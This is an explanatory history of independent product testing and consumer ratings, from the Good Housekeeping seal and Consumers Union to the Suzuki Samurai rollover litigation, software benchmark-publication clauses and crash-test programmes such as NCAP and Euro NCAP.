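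The FTC's order of May 1941 was fairly mild. It required the magazine to state the limits of its guarantee clearly. The FTC found that the guarantee had covered only a product's construction and chemical composition, while readers thought it covered the advertised results. A face cream could contain exactly what its maker had declared and still do nothing for the skin. TRUSTe's privacy seal had much the same problem sixty years later.

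In response, Good Housekeeping replaced the words "tested and approved" on the seal with a promise of a refund or replacement. It also began to let makers show the seal in advertisements. As a result of the order, the seal described its scope more accurately, but it was now available only to products whose makers paid to advertise in the magazine. The refund promise gave the magazine only a small financial stake in quality, because few people claim refunds on inexpensive products.

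Public trust in a mark is a poor guide to how much testing lies behind it. In a Delaware survey published in 1975, 98% of people recognised the magazine's seal, more than recognised the Underwriters Laboratories mark. Yet Time's *No Seal of Approval* reports that Benjamin Rosenthal, a congressman who investigated such seals, thought the main criterion for getting one was the maker's willingness to advertise in the magazine.

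### From a best-seller to Consumers Union

Stuart Chase, an economist, and Frederick Schlink, an engineer who had worked at the US Bureau of Standards, suggested a different way to pay for tests in their 1927 book *Your Money's Worth*. They thought buyers learned almost nothing useful from advertising and that impartial tests could replace it. They estimated that it would cost about a million dollars to drive every current model of car for 10,000 miles under controlled conditions and publish fuel use, breakdowns and braking distances in parallel columns. They expected such lists to force persistently bad models off the market.

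The book sold well, and readers wanted to know which brands to buy. *Consumer Conflict* (Smith, 2018) describes how Chase and Schlink set up a consumers' club that became Consumers' Research in 1929, a non-profit organisation funded by its subscribers. Subscribers to the fuller edition of its bulletin had to promise not to share it outside their household. This reduced the risk of libel suits and discouraged people from reading it without paying, but also kept the findings from most of the buying public. Even so, the publisher of an advertising trade magazine complained that forty or fifty thousand people would not buy a box of dog biscuits without Schlink's approval.

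In September 1935, 41 workers at Consumers' Research went on strike over pay, staff turnover, the laboratory's rural location and Schlink's autocratic management. The strike lasted six months and sometimes turned violent. The National Labor Relations Board sided with the strikers, but Consumers' Research ignored its ruling. Some of the strikers founded a rival, Consumers Union, in February 1936. Its leaders were Arthur Kallet, a former board member of Consumers' Research, and Colston Warne, an economics professor.

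The two groups also disagreed about what a consumer organisation was for, a split the sociologist Hayagreeva Rao later studied. Schlink wanted experts to tell subscribers which goods were worth the money. The founders of Consumers Union also cared about the workers who made them, and wrote in their first editorial that technical information would not feed a textile worker's family living on $11 a week. Their magazine, later called Consumer Reports, covered labour conditions as well as product quality.

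Consumers Union started with very little money. In the 1930s it concentrated on small, inexpensive items because it had decided to buy whatever it tested (Bily, 2022, *Consumers Union of the United States*). It also covered some larger products, including refrigerators, whose energy efficiency it reviewed in 1936, according to Consumer Reports' *90 Years of Impact*.

Some sixty newspapers and magazines, including the New York Times, made it hard for Consumers Union to find subscribers by refusing to sell it advertising space. They depended on the companies whose products it criticised. Like the AMA, they could exert pressure by refusing advertisements, in this case against a tester. Consumers Union carried no advertisements itself, so it needed new readers more than an ordinary magazine did.

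The accusations of communism were more dangerous. Schlink believed that communists had organised the strike. J. B. Matthews, an executive at Consumers' Research who had moved from the far left to the far right, became head of research for the congressional committee on "un-American" activities. In December 1939 the committee released a report in which Matthews described Consumers Union as a communist front. Around the same time, the general manager of Hearst's magazines blamed the FTC's case against Good Housekeeping on subversive groups that wanted to destroy advertising.

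Several founders of Consumers Union were certainly well to the left, but their accusers offered little evidence that politics had affected the test results. Even so, a subscription could look suspicious, especially for a teacher or a government employee, and the House Un-American Activities Committee did not clear the organization until 1954. The Second World War also took many new goods off the market, which left less to compare. Consumers Union recovered after 1945, when millions of families were buying their first washing machine or television and had no experience to guide them.

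By then the magazine had dropped most of its early politics. Smith cites the historian Inger Stole, who thinks its leaders grew tired of the attacks and found that product testing was politically safe and made economic sense. Dropping the politics may also have helped the ratings, because readers can use a reliable report on refrigerators whatever their politics.

### What the rules protect against

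Consumers Union based its reputation on a few strict rules about money and samples, because it could not rely on insurers or a famous chemist. It still follows most of those rules, and changed its name to Consumer Reports in 2012.

Its shoppers buy products anonymously and pay full retail price. A maker that knew which unit was going to the laboratory could check it first or build it more carefully. Suppose one dishwasher in ten leaks. A maker that chooses its own sample will never send a leaking one, while an anonymous shopper has a 10% chance of buying one. Buying three raises the chance of finding a leak to 27%. Buying anonymously removes this bias, but a tester that can afford only a few units will still miss many faults.

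Refusing free samples also keeps makers from deciding what gets tested. Consumer Reports can test anything it can afford to buy, but a reviewer who relies on loaned cars or cameras may lose access after a harsh review, and a maker can choose not to send a weak product.

Manufacturers cannot threaten to withdraw advertising from a consumer union that accepts none. At the AMA and Good Housekeeping, the publisher had a conflict of interest even without a bribe, because it knew which decisions would bring in revenue.

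For most of its history, Consumer Reports has also barred manufacturers from using its ratings in their advertising. This stops them from quoting one favorable sentence from a critical review, and it stops the magazine from earning licence fees by giving good ratings. But a shopper who doesn't read the magazine may never learn which toaster was rated best, whereas a certification mark on the box would reach that shopper.

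None of these rules makes a test accurate. They remove reasons to cheat, and readers still have to trust the engineers' competence.

### What the testing costs

Buying everything at retail is expensive. Consumer Reports' *Research & Testing* lists 63 laboratories, more than 130 researchers and testing experts, a 327-acre car-testing centre and over $30 million in annual spending on tests, ratings and reviews. In fiscal year 2024, Consumer Reports tested more than 2,300 products and services in over 100 categories.

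Most of Consumer Reports' money comes from readers. It had 5 million members in fiscal year 2025, and it also has hundreds of thousands of donors. If testing costs $30 million, that is about $6 per member. No single member or manufacturer can do much damage by withdrawing. Its *Financial Statements 2023* (2023) show net assets of about $280 million, which should help it survive a bad year or an expensive lawsuit.

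Two newer sources of income strain the old rules. One is the subscriptions Consumer Reports now sells to its test and survey data, including to manufacturers. The stated aim is to improve products before they go on sale, which could well do more good than warning people about bad ones afterwards. Manufacturers do not pay to be rated and cannot choose which products Consumer Reports tests, but those that subscribe could cancel, and Consumer Reports would lose that income.

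Consumer Reports also earns commissions when readers buy products through some shopping links on its website. This resembles the shopping service that got Good Housekeeping into trouble in 1939, except that Consumer Reports discloses the commissions. The commissions still give it a small reason to prefer that readers buy something rather than keep their old machine. Both kinds of income are probably harmless while they remain small compared with what members pay, but they would be more worrying if membership fell.

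### How a weighted rating works

Even a tester with no conflicts of interest has to make choices that affect which product wins. Suppose a magazine scores two washing machines out of 100 on each of cleaning, reliability and quietness, then multiplies each score by a weight and adds up the results.

| | Machine A | Machine B |
|---|---|---|
| Cleaning | 90 | 70 |
| Reliability | 60 | 85 |
| Quietness | 70 | 80 |
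| Overall, with weights of 60%, 20% and 20% | 80 | 75 |
| Overall, with weights of 40%, 40% and 20% | 74 | 78 |

If cleaning counts for 60% of the score, machine A wins by five points. If the magazine shifts 20 percentage points of weight from cleaning to reliability, B wins by four, even though the laboratory results are the same. With quietness fixed at 20%, B overtakes A when the weight on cleaning drops below about 49%. No experiment can determine whether that weight should be 45% or 55%, because the answer depends on how much a buyer minds a stained shirt compared with a visit from the repairman.

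The scores involve judgement too. Suppose A makes 52 decibels of noise and B makes 50, a difference most people would barely notice. The magazine might reasonably give them 70 and 80 for quietness, as in the table. But suppose it instead gave 100 to the quietest machine in the test and 0 to the loudest. If A and B were the only machines tested, B would then win by 79 to 66, even under the first set of weights.

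A tester must also decide what to leave out, because ignoring a factor such as repair costs gives it a weight of zero. Some faults should not be averaged with other results. A washing machine that gives its owner an electric shock should not score well overall just because it cleans clothes well. Testers often prevent this with a separate rule that caps the overall score of an unsafe product.

Publishing the weights and the separate scores is the best protection. Readers who care more about noise can then calculate their own totals, and a maker that objects to the result has to say which choice was wrong. Publishing them also shows makers where extra effort would raise the score the most, which is useful if the score measures the right things.

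Consumer Reports supplements its laboratory scores with member surveys. It invites roughly 3 million members to take part each year and uses their answers to predict reliability and estimate owner satisfaction. The surveys help with projection, which means using a product's behavior in a test to infer how it will behave in use. A laboratory can run a dishwasher for weeks, but thousands of owners can report what happened over five years. However, members may not treat their machines as other people do. They also report on models already sold, so a company that has just redesigned its dishwasher may get a better or worse prediction than the new model deserves.

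### Britain and West Germany

The American model spread to Britain in 1957, when the sociologist Michael Young and a small group of volunteers started the Consumers' Association in a converted garage in east London, helped by a grant from Consumers Union. Their magazine, *Which?*, compared everyday goods such as electric kettles and aspirin, took no advertising and bought its samples in ordinary shops. It had roughly half a million subscribers by the end of the 1960s. British libel law was a serious threat to a magazine that named bad products, so lawyers checked its reports carefully.

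In West Germany, consumer groups were too weak to pay for large-scale testing, and in 1964 the federal government founded Stiftung Warentest ("product-testing foundation") in Berlin. Its magazine, *test*, first appeared in 1966. Yearly government grants allowed it to do without advertising. Like the British and American magazines, the foundation buys products anonymously. It grades them on a scale like the one used in German schools and prints the weight of each group of tests next to the results.

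A government that pays for tests might interfere with them. In the 1960s the West German state ran the telephone service and owned shares in large manufacturers, so ministers could have had reasons to protect either. The founders tried to prevent interference by making the tester a foundation with its own management, so that no ministry decided what to test or which grade to give. Its board of trustees includes people from industry as well as consumer groups, and before a test the foundation consults outside experts, some from manufacturers, about its methods.

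State money does not seem to have harmed public trust. Surveys regularly rank Stiftung Warentest among the most trusted institutions in Germany, and manufacturers print its grades on their packaging, which they would be unlikely to do if shoppers thought the grades were political. Popularity alone can mislead, as it did with the Good Housekeeping seal, but Stiftung Warentest also has a long record of giving poor grades to well-known German brands, and there is no famous case of a minister suppressing a result. It also relies much less on state grants than it once did, and now earns most of its income from selling magazines and online reports.

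The British and German testers have both dropped the American ban on makers' use of ratings. *Which?* charges makers to display its "Best Buy" logo, and since 2013 Stiftung Warentest has required a paid licence for its own. Makers pay only after the result is known, and they cannot buy a better one. But a tester that sells logos earns more in a year when it gives many good grades, so this income may deserve closer scrutiny than the government's grants did, because the grants did not depend on test results.

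The grants also gave Stiftung Warentest time in its first years to buy sewing machines and work out how to test them. Consumers Union, by contrast, had to find subscribers while newspapers refused its advertisements and a congressional committee called it a communist front, and it could easily have failed.

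## What bad ratings did: lost sales, redesigns and lawsuits, 1970 to 2018

By the 1980s a bad rating in Consumer Reports, the magazine of Consumers Union, could seriously harm a product. The best-documented case is the Suzuki Samurai, a small, inexpensive sport utility vehicle (SUV), because Suzuki sued and its lawyers obtained the testers' logs and videotapes. Suzuki spent years defending the Samurai, while other carmakers have fixed a fault within weeks of a bad finding. Some software companies have tried to stop testers from publishing.

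### How the Samurai tipped

Suzuki introduced the Samurai in the United States in 1985 and sold about 81,000 in 1987. It was light, short and narrow, with a high centre of gravity. In a hard turn, most cars slide before they tip because their tyres lose grip first. A tall, narrow vehicle may tip while its tyres are still gripping, which is usually more dangerous than a slide.

Consumers Union was worried about the Samurai before the formal test began. Journalists had reported that it rolled over too readily, and the one Consumers Union bought fell onto its side at low speed while staff were breaking it in.

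The test imitated a driver swerving around an obstacle. Drivers steered each vehicle through a 240-foot double lane change marked with traffic cones, going faster each time until they could no longer avoid the cones, according to a Consumers Union statement reprinted by The Auto Channel, *Jim Guest President, Consumer Reports Comments on 9th Circuit Opinion* (2003). Consumers Union had used this course since 1973.

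On 20 April 1988 two professional drivers took the Samurai through the course 37 times without a tip-up. They rated it above the other SUVs, and one wrote "no real problem" in the log. Irwin Landau, the magazine's editorial director, was at the track. A former employee later claimed that Landau had said, "If you can't find someone to roll this car, I will." R. David Pittle, the technical director, who was not a professional driver, then drove the car. After nine uneventful runs he steered off the usual path, the right-hand wheels rose about eight inches, and some of the staff cheered.

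Pittle asked the testers to lay out a new course that followed this path. It was as long as the old one but had sharper turns. On 26 April the Samurai tipped on the new course too, but only after several runs without tipping. On 2 June Consumers Union announced that it had rated the Samurai "not acceptable", its first such rating for a car in ten years. It called on Suzuki to recall every Samurai and refund the owners.

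### Was the test rigged?

Suzuki argued that Consumers Union had decided on the result in advance and changed the test until it got that result. The company's summary of its case, in The Auto Channel's *Court Rules Consumers Union Must Face Trial On Suzuki's Charges* (2002), lists 71 runs for the Samurai over three days, compared with 54 for the Jeep Wrangler, 35 for the Jeep Cherokee and 29 for the Isuzu Trooper II. On the new course, the Samurai made 17 runs and the Trooper II made four, hitting cones in three of them.

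*Order Granting Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment*, from the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California, lists more of Suzuki's evidence. Landau drafted the article before the other vehicles had finished the new course, and praised one of them for results it had not yet achieved. On the last day of testing, when the drivers could not tip the Samurai, Pittle complained on videotape that they were getting "no lift off the ground". Suzuki also alleged that Consumers Union had a financial motive, because it had overspent on buildings and later used the Samurai story to raise money.

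The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car-safety regulator, gave Suzuki some support. In September 1988 it refused requests for a recall, saying that the magazine's procedures had no scientific basis and that the right steering could probably roll any light utility vehicle. NHTSA doubted that the test predicted real crashes, because it saw no link between the two.

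Consumers Union replied that it had good reason to investigate further. Its own Samurai had already fallen over in ordinary driving, and a tester who then sees no problem on the usual course may reasonably doubt that the course is adequate. In its *Reply Brief for the Petitioner* (2003), Consumers Union pointed out that the staff had also cheered runs by Pittle in which the wheels stayed on the ground. It questioned whether Landau had made the famous remark and said that nobody had told employees to skew the test. Pittle told the Senate in *CU Statement to the US Senate Regarding Safety Risks of SUVs* (2003) that the rating was based on repeated tests, including tests of a second Samurai.

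The magazine had also told readers that it changed the test course. Judge Alex Kozinski, dissenting in the Ninth Circuit case *Suzuki Motor Corp. v. Consumers Union of U.S.* (2003), noted that the magazine's 6,500-word article said the Samurai had done well on the standard course and much worse than its rivals on the harder one. That disclosure is hard to reconcile with a plan to deceive, although Consumers Union refused to give Suzuki the logs and tapes in 1988.

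The unequal number of runs is a more serious problem than the cheering. Suppose two vehicles each have a one in ten chance of tipping on any run. Seventeen runs would produce at least one tip-up 83% of the time, but four runs only 34%. A tester that keeps testing the vehicle it suspects will therefore tend to confirm its suspicion, even if everyone is honest.

Later results gave Consumers Union some support against NHTSA's suggestion that the sharper course might tip any tall vehicle. By 2003, Consumers Union had tested 136 SUVs, minivans and pickups on the course and rated only three designs "not acceptable". It also cited more than 200 deaths in Samurai rollovers, but that total does not show whether the Samurai was more dangerous than similar vehicles with similar drivers, and NHTSA had concluded that it was no worse than others of its type.

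The evidence suggests that the testers probably didn't fake a rollover, but expected one and were pleased to get it. Still, the magazine exaggerated in 1996 when it wrote that the Samurai "easily rolls over in turns", because professionals had made 37 clean runs in it.

### What the rating cost Suzuki

Suzuki sold 2,199 Samurais in June 1988, 70.6% fewer than in June 1987, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Suzuki Samurai Sales Off 70.6%* (1988). Sales in May 1988 were 6,074, according to Time, so the one-month drop was nearly as steep.

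To counter the magazine's findings, Suzuki started buying television time the night before the press conference, without knowing exactly what the testers would say. It spent $1.5 million on extra advertising in ten days and offered $2,000 off a vehicle that cost about $8,000. The Los Angeles Times' *August Surge in Purchases Puts Dent in Inventory* (1988) reported that sales reached a record 12,208 in August, at a cost to Suzuki of about $30 million. Many buyers were apparently willing to accept the risk, or to doubt the magazine, in return for a discount of about 25%.

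Sales fell again when the discount ended. Suzuki sold 560 Samurais in September. It had warned of a shortage of stock but had still expected to sell about 2,000 a month. Some August buyers had probably just bought earlier than they otherwise would have. In the first eight months of 1989, Suzuki sold about 3,400 Samurais.

The damage may have spread to Suzuki's other vehicles. General Motors sold versions of two of them, the Sidekick and the Swift, under its own Geo name. The Los Angeles Times' *Suzuki Falls Victim to Its Own Samurai* (1989) describes the Geo line as increasingly popular while Suzuki's dealers could hardly sell the same designs. This suggests the Suzuki name was the problem, although General Motors also had more dealers and more money for advertising. Some analysts blamed Suzuki's long decline on the market's shift to larger vehicles.

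Suzuki stopped selling the Samurai in the United States in 1995. The rating was probably the main reason the vehicle lost its market, but Suzuki still did not agree that the design was unsafe.

### What a manufacturer has to prove

American law makes it very hard for a manufacturer to win damages over a bad review. The leading case began with a May 1970 Consumer Reports review, which said that the sound of instruments played through a Bose loudspeaker system tended to wander "about the room". Bose sued the magazine's publisher, Consumers Union. A trial judge decided that the sound wandered along the wall between the speakers, that the reviewer knew this, and that Consumers Union was liable.

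In *Bose Corp. v. Consumers Union of United States, Inc.* (1984), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled for the magazine, fourteen years after the review. The court held that Bose had to prove both that the statement was false and that it was published with "actual malice". In law, that means the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. The proof must be "clear and convincing", a higher standard than in most civil cases, and appeal judges must examine the whole record for themselves. The reviewer had chosen his words badly, but that did not show that he knew they were wrong when he wrote them.

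The actual malice rule comes from libel cases brought by public officials, and Bose had not contested its extension to products. Tannenbaum (2003), in *'Actual malice' and product disparagement*, points out that the Supreme Court has never directly decided whether the rule applies to criticism of a product, although most lower courts have assumed that it does.

The actual-malice rule protects honest mistakes, which every tester eventually makes. But it also means that a manufacturer gains little by showing that a test was poor unless it can show that the testers knew. Its lawyers therefore search for careless remarks and financial motives as evidence of the testers' state of mind, which is why the cheering at the track became so important.

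### Suzuki and Isuzu in court

Suzuki sued in April 1996, eight years after the review. By then it was too late to sue over the original article, so Suzuki sued over later repetitions of the claim, including one in the magazine's 60th-anniversary issue. It eventually asked for about $60 million. Consumers Union thought Suzuki was suing to help itself in other court cases. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Suzuki Sues Magazine for Critical Samurai Review* (1996), the company was appealing a $90 million award to a woman paralysed in a Samurai crash and had settled most of some 200 other claims.

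In May 2000 a district judge dismissed the suit without a trial. The judge held that a tester may start with a safety concern, make its tests harder when a problem appears and disagree with the government, and that none of this is clear evidence of deliberate or reckless falsehood. The ruling did not depend on whether the Samurai was stable or the test was sound.

An appeal court reversed the decision by two votes to one in June 2002. The majority thought a reasonable jury could find that Consumers Union had sought a "predetermined result". The full court declined to rehear the case in May 2003, over the objections of eleven judges. Judge Kozinski, writing for them, warned of "the death of consumer ratings" if such a candid article could lead to a trial. He argued that determined lawyers could pick apart any review in front of a jury. The Supreme Court refused to hear the case that November.

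Suzuki and Consumers Union settled in July 2004. The Los Angeles Times' *Suzuki, Consumer Reports Settle Case* reports that Suzuki received no money and the magazine retracted nothing. But Consumers Union agreed that readers might have misunderstood the word "easily", and said it had never meant that the Samurai easily rolled over in routine driving. It also promised not to mention the tests in advertising or fundraising.

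Isuzu took a similar case to a verdict. In 1996 Consumers Union rated the 1995–96 Isuzu Trooper "not acceptable" after two of its wheels left the ground in 75 of 192 runs. Isuzu sued for $242 million, alleging that the testers had tipped the vehicle on purpose. In April 2000, after a two-month trial, a jury found that eight of the 17 disputed statements were false. It also found that the magazine had recklessly disregarded the truth in one of the eight, but it awarded Isuzu no damages.

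Both sides claimed victory. Isuzu, in a statement in The Auto Channel's *Jury Finds CU Made False Statements* (2000), stressed the jury's finding that the testers had driven the Trooper differently from other SUVs. Suzuki had made the same complaint, and the problem is hard to avoid when a human driver steers. Consumers Union might well have lost without the actual-malice rule. The foreman, quoted in CBS News' *Jury Clears Consumer Reports*, said that eight of the ten jurors had wanted to give Isuzu as much as $25 million but could not find clear and convincing evidence that Consumers Union had set out to harm the Trooper.

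Even with the rule, defending a test is expensive. Consumers Union had spent more than $5 million on the Suzuki case before any trial, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press. A large magazine can survive that expense, but a small laboratory might drop a finding it believed to be correct to avoid a lawsuit.

### Germany's test of the test

German courts have focused more on how the tester worked than on what it privately believed. In November 1969 Stiftung Warentest, the state-founded product tester, published a comparison of ski safety bindings. A leading manufacturer sued to stop it from repeating the results, arguing that no settled scientific principles existed for judging bindings and that the tester had chosen an unrepresentative sample and departed from its own test plan.

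The Federal Court of Justice rejected the claim on 9 December 1975. It held that a product test must be neutral, expert and objective. Objectivity requires a genuine effort to be correct, not a correct result, but the tester's methods and conclusions must be defensible. Within those limits, the tester may choose its own criteria. In 1987 the court applied the same principles in a case involving a maker of garden shredders. It allowed the foundation to set stricter safety requirements than the official German standards and to let a poor safety grade lower the overall grade.

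BDI's *Spielraum der Industrie bei Waren- und Dienstleistungstests der Stiftung Warentest*, a 2011 guide from the federation of German industry, tells manufacturers that suing is usually a waste of money. It recommends that they use their seats on the foundation's advisory boards to object to a method before the test. An objection at that stage can improve the test instead of only punishing the tester afterwards, as a lawsuit does.

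The German rule might have been more useful to Suzuki than the American one. Suzuki could have argued, without having to prove what Landau or Pittle believed, that giving one vehicle 17 runs and another four did not make a defensible comparison. Consumers Union could have defended the new course as a reasonable response to an earlier rollover.

The German protection also has limits. In 2020 Stiftung Warentest graded a Pyrexx smoke detector "poor", and years later it withdrew the grade because the test conditions had disadvantaged the product. In 2026 the Higher Regional Court in Frankfurt held the foundation liable in principle for the consequences. Euro Security's *When tests become a matter of market power* (2026) calls the decision a turning point. As of 2011, no final judgment had made the foundation pay damages. The ruling gives the foundation a stronger reason to check its methods,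 but may also make it more reluctant to publish harsh grades.

### Repairs in 24 days and nine days

On 13 April 2010 Consumer Reports told readers not to buy the Lexus GX 460, a large SUV made by Toyota. The magazine's test drivers had entered a bend fast and then lifted off the accelerator, as a driver might if a motorway exit was tighter than it looked. The rear slid out until the vehicle was almost sideways. Only then did the electronic stability control, which brakes individual wheels to stop a skid, bring it back. The magazine knew of no injuries caused by the fault.

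Toyota suspended American sales the same day. On 19 April it announced a recall of about 9,400 vehicles to reprogram the stability control. Consumer Reports repeated the manoeuvre with the new software and found that the system now acted in time. It lifted its warning on 7 May, 24 days after issuing it.

Tesla improved the Model 3's brakes within nine days of a bad rating from Consumer Reports. On 21 May 2018 the magazine declined to recommend the car because it needed 152 feet to stop from 60 miles per hour, about seven feet more than a Ford F-150 pickup truck. The first stop had been much shorter, but the testers could not repeat it, and a second Model 3, borrowed from its owner, had the same problem. Tesla updated the cars' anti-lock brake software over the internet. The magazine's car then stopped in 133 feet, and Consumer Reports recommended the Model 3 on 30 May.

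If both versions slow down at a steady rate, the car with the old software is still travelling at about 21 miles per hour when it reaches the point where the updated one stopped, and it needs another 19 feet to stop.

Both companies acted before they knew how many buyers they would lose. Toyota took the GX 460 off sale before customers could react, and Tesla could not build cars fast enough for the hundreds of thousands of people on its waiting list. Toyota was also in the middle of a scandal over unintended acceleration, and Congress had questioned its president in February. The companies therefore more likely acted out of embarrassment, or fear of something worse, than because of lost sales, although a carmaker may also act early because it expects sales to fall.

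The cost of the remedy mattered at least as much. Toyota and Tesla could correct the fault with software. Suzuki would have had to change the shape of a vehicle already on the road in large numbers, or buy back every one, while facing six class actions. It fought the rating even though its sales fell far more than theirs. A bad rating seems most likely to produce a quick redesign when engineers can reproduce the fault and fix it cheaply.

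### A rating that was wrong

In January 2007 Consumer Reports published crash tests of 12 infant car seats and reported that most of them had failed disastrously. It recommended only two. An outside laboratory had run the tests, which were supposed to include a side impact at 38 miles per hour.

NHTSA examined the data and found that the side impacts had been far more violent than a 38 mph collision. When a moving car hits a stationary one of equal weight and the two move off together, the struck car reaches only about half the other car's original speed. A child seat in a stationary car hit at 38 mph therefore changes speed by about 19 mph. The laboratory had subjected the seats to a change of roughly the full 38 mph, which corresponds to a collision at more than 70 mph. Consumer Reports withdrew the article two weeks after publishing it.

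The magazine carried no advertising and had bought the seats itself, but these usual protections did not help, because it had not noticed that its contractor was simulating the wrong crash. It should perhaps have double-checked a result in which most of the seats on the market failed, since all of them had to meet a federal standard.

The mistake gave the behavioural scientist Uri Simonsohn an unusual chance to study how buyers treat a rating that turns out to be false. In an article published in 2011, he compared what bidders paid for different infant seats on eBay, where prices can respond within days, before the report, during the two weeks it stood, and after the retraction. Bidders reacted to the ratings but promptly stopped taking them into account once the magazine withdrew them.

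That was surprising because, in laboratory experiments, information often keeps influencing people after an experimenter tells them to ignore it. Parents bidding on a safety seat probably pay more attention than most shoppers, so the result may not hold for someone who half remembers a bad review of a toaster.

The Samurai did not recover in the same way after NHTSA disputed its rating. One likely reason is that the magazine withdrew the car-seat ratings but stood by its verdict on the Samurai, so buyers had to decide whether to believe the magazine or the regulator. A tester that retracts a mistake can undo much of the harm, so it has good reason to do so quickly. Retracting may also help its reputation, since readers learn that it will admit an error.

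### Contracts that forbid publication

A magazine that buys a kettle in a shop can usually publish whatever it finds, but a software licence can forbid publishing test results. In 1983 David DeWitt, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, and two colleagues published speed tests of several database programs, and Oracle's did badly. By DeWitt's account, Oracle's chief executive, Larry Ellison, complained to the head of DeWitt's department. Oracle then added a term to its licence that barred customers from publishing benchmark results without its permission. Other database companies copied the term, which programmers call a DeWitt clause.

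Testers cannot avoid such a clause by buying anonymously, because every customer has to accept the licence. For years academics who compared commercial databases replaced the products' names with labels such as "System A". Other researchers could still learn from the results, but buyers could not use them to choose a product, and no company was held accountable for a poor score.

A database has hundreds of settings, and a tester who doesn't know the product, or who works for a competitor, can easily make it look slow, so vendors have a reasonable argument for some control over benchmarks. This justifies requiring testers to publish their settings, but it doesn't justify a vendor veto, because a vendor with a veto will approve mainly flattering results. Even if the published benchmarks are accurate, they will then give buyers too favourable a picture.

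American law restricts contract clauses that stop customers from publishing reviews or test results, but it has not abolished them. In 2003 a New York court ruled against Network Associates, a security software company that had told customers they could not publish reviews without its consent. A 2016 federal law voids standard contract terms that stop consumers from reviewing what they buy, but it is less clear how far it protects professional laboratories. Some vendors have dropped their clauses voluntarily, including the data companies Databricks and Snowflake in 2021. The terms of service for AI models raise similar problems.

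In February 2017, the security company CrowdStrike asked a federal court in Delaware to stop NSS Labs, a Texas firm that tested security products, from publishing a comparison of programs that protect computers from attack. CrowdStrike had earlier hired NSS to test its Falcon software privately and was unhappy with the work. It alleged that NSS had then obtained Falcon through another company, in breach of its terms. The court refused to block publication, and NSS published the comparison the next day, with a poor rating for CrowdStrike.

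CrowdStrike also disputed the test's accuracy, saying that NSS had tested Falcon with some of its protective features switched off, which would make the results a poor guide to how the product worked for customers. The lawsuit continued after NSS published its results. In 2018 NSS sued CrowdStrike, two other vendors and an industry standards group, accusing them of conspiring to prevent independent tests. It later dropped the case.

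CrowdStrike and NSS settled in 2019. NSS withdrew its rating, saying it had not configured Falcon properly and the results were inaccurate. CrowdStrike may have been right from the start, since misconfiguration is a common and serious mistake in software testing. But NSS made the admission to end an expensive lawsuit, so it is weaker evidence than the car-seat retraction, which Consumer Reports made within two weeks of publishing. NSS closed in 2020 and blamed the pandemic.

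## Crash-test ratings and the redesign of cars, 1978 to 2026

A carmaker cannot use a licence to stop a tester from buying and crash-testing its cars. But every crash test destroys a car, and few magazines can afford many tests. Three programmes with wealthier backers have done most of the published crash testing in America and Europe.

NHTSA, the US car-safety regulator, started its New Car Assessment Program (NCAP) in 1978. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American car insurers fund, began publishing crash ratings in 1995. Euro NCAP published its first results in 1997. Its founders included the British, Swedish and Dutch governments, the AA (a British motoring organisation) and the FIA (an international federation of motoring clubs).

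### Ratings and legal requirements

A car must meet legal crash requirements to go on sale, but it can be sold with a one-star rating. The law treats all passing cars alike, so a maker gains no legal advantage by exceeding the minimum. Ratings show buyers how far above the minimum a car is. When NCAP began, federal safety standards used crashes at 30 miles per hour, and NHTSA ran its NCAP tests at 35. Because energy rises with the square of speed, the NCAP crashes involved about 36% more energy.

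Ratings are also easier to introduce than laws. According to a 2002 National Academies study for Congress, NHTSA spent about 20 years considering a minimum standard for rollovers. The agency gave up in 1994, and later noted that such a standard would have eliminated the popular compact SUV. It published information on rollover risk instead, which left those vehicles on sale.

### From a crash to a rating

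In the small-overlap test, which the IIHS uses to grade cars, a car hits a rigid barrier with a rounded edge at 64 km/h (40 mph), and the barrier overlaps only the outer 25% of the car's width (Mueller and Nolan, 2016, *Comparison of vehicle structure and occupant responses*). This imitates a crash in which a car's front corner hits a tree, a pole or another car. The test is hard because the barrier misses most of the structure that crumples to absorb a frontal crash, and the crash may push the front wheel back towards the driver's feet.

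Sensors in a dummy record the forces on its body. For one driver-side test of a Toyota RAV4, IIHS's *Small overlap front* lists a chest compression of 18 millimetres, which is low, and a "tibia index" of 1.29 for the left leg and 0.38 for the right. The index combines the bending and squeezing of the shin, and a value above 1 indicates a serious risk of fracture. A real driver in that crash might have broken the left shin but otherwise avoided serious injury.

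The engineers also measure how far the car's structure has moved into the space around the driver, and study film of the crash to see whether the belt and airbags controlled the dummy's movement. They grade each part of the result and convert the grades into demerits. A car with 3 or fewer demerits is rated "good" overall, and one with 20 or more is rated "poor", with "acceptable" and "marginal" in between. A poor grade for the head or chest adds 20 demerits, which is enough to make the overall rating poor. A poor grade for the lower leg and foot adds only 4, but that still rules out a good rating.

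NHTSA's stars originally represented the chance of serious injury in the type of crash tested. Under the system it adopted in the 1990s, five stars in the frontal test meant a chance of 10% or less, and one star meant 46% or more.

These frontal ratings don't allow a fair comparison between large and small cars, because a car that hits a fixed barrier has to absorb only its own energy. If a heavy car and a light one with the same rating hit each other head-on, the light one changes speed more and its driver is more likely to die.

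### Euro NCAP's first results

Euro NCAP published its first results on 4 February 1997, for seven small cars. The maximum score was four stars. The Ford Fiesta and Volkswagen Polo got three, and models from Fiat, Nissan, Vauxhall and Renault got two. The Rover 100, which sold very well in Britain, got one. According to the car magazine Evo, the Rover's dashboard and steering column moved so far towards the dummy that the airbag was useless.

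Carmakers attacked the tests, saying that cars would have to be built like battering rams to pass. According to Global NCAP's *Euro NCAP Marks 20th Anniversary Of Life-Saving Crash Tests*, they also said it was "impossible" for any car to get four stars. Five months later, the Volvo S40 was the only one of 13 family cars to get four stars (Euro NCAP, 1997). Its rating was not evidence that Euro NCAP had changed any designs, because Volvo had put the S40 on sale before the programme published anything.

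Sales of the Rover 100 collapsed. Evo reports that Rover withdrew it six months after the results, and What Car?'s *The history of Euro NCAP crash tests* says the results had put off too many buyers. The car was also old, with a body dating from 1980, and a stronger body would have required a new car. The two-star models stayed on sale, so a mediocre rating evidently did not force a manufacturer to withdraw a car.

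Better evidence of influence came over the next few years, as makers replaced older models. In June 2001, the Renault Laguna became the first car to earn five stars, a grade Euro NCAP had since added. The Renault Modus earned five stars in November 2004, which some people had suggested was too much to ask of a small car. According to the European Commission's road-safety pages, which give this history, makers increasingly saw five stars as the goal for all their new models. Euro NCAP does not deserve all the credit, because European law began to require offset frontal and side-impact tests for new types of car in 1998.

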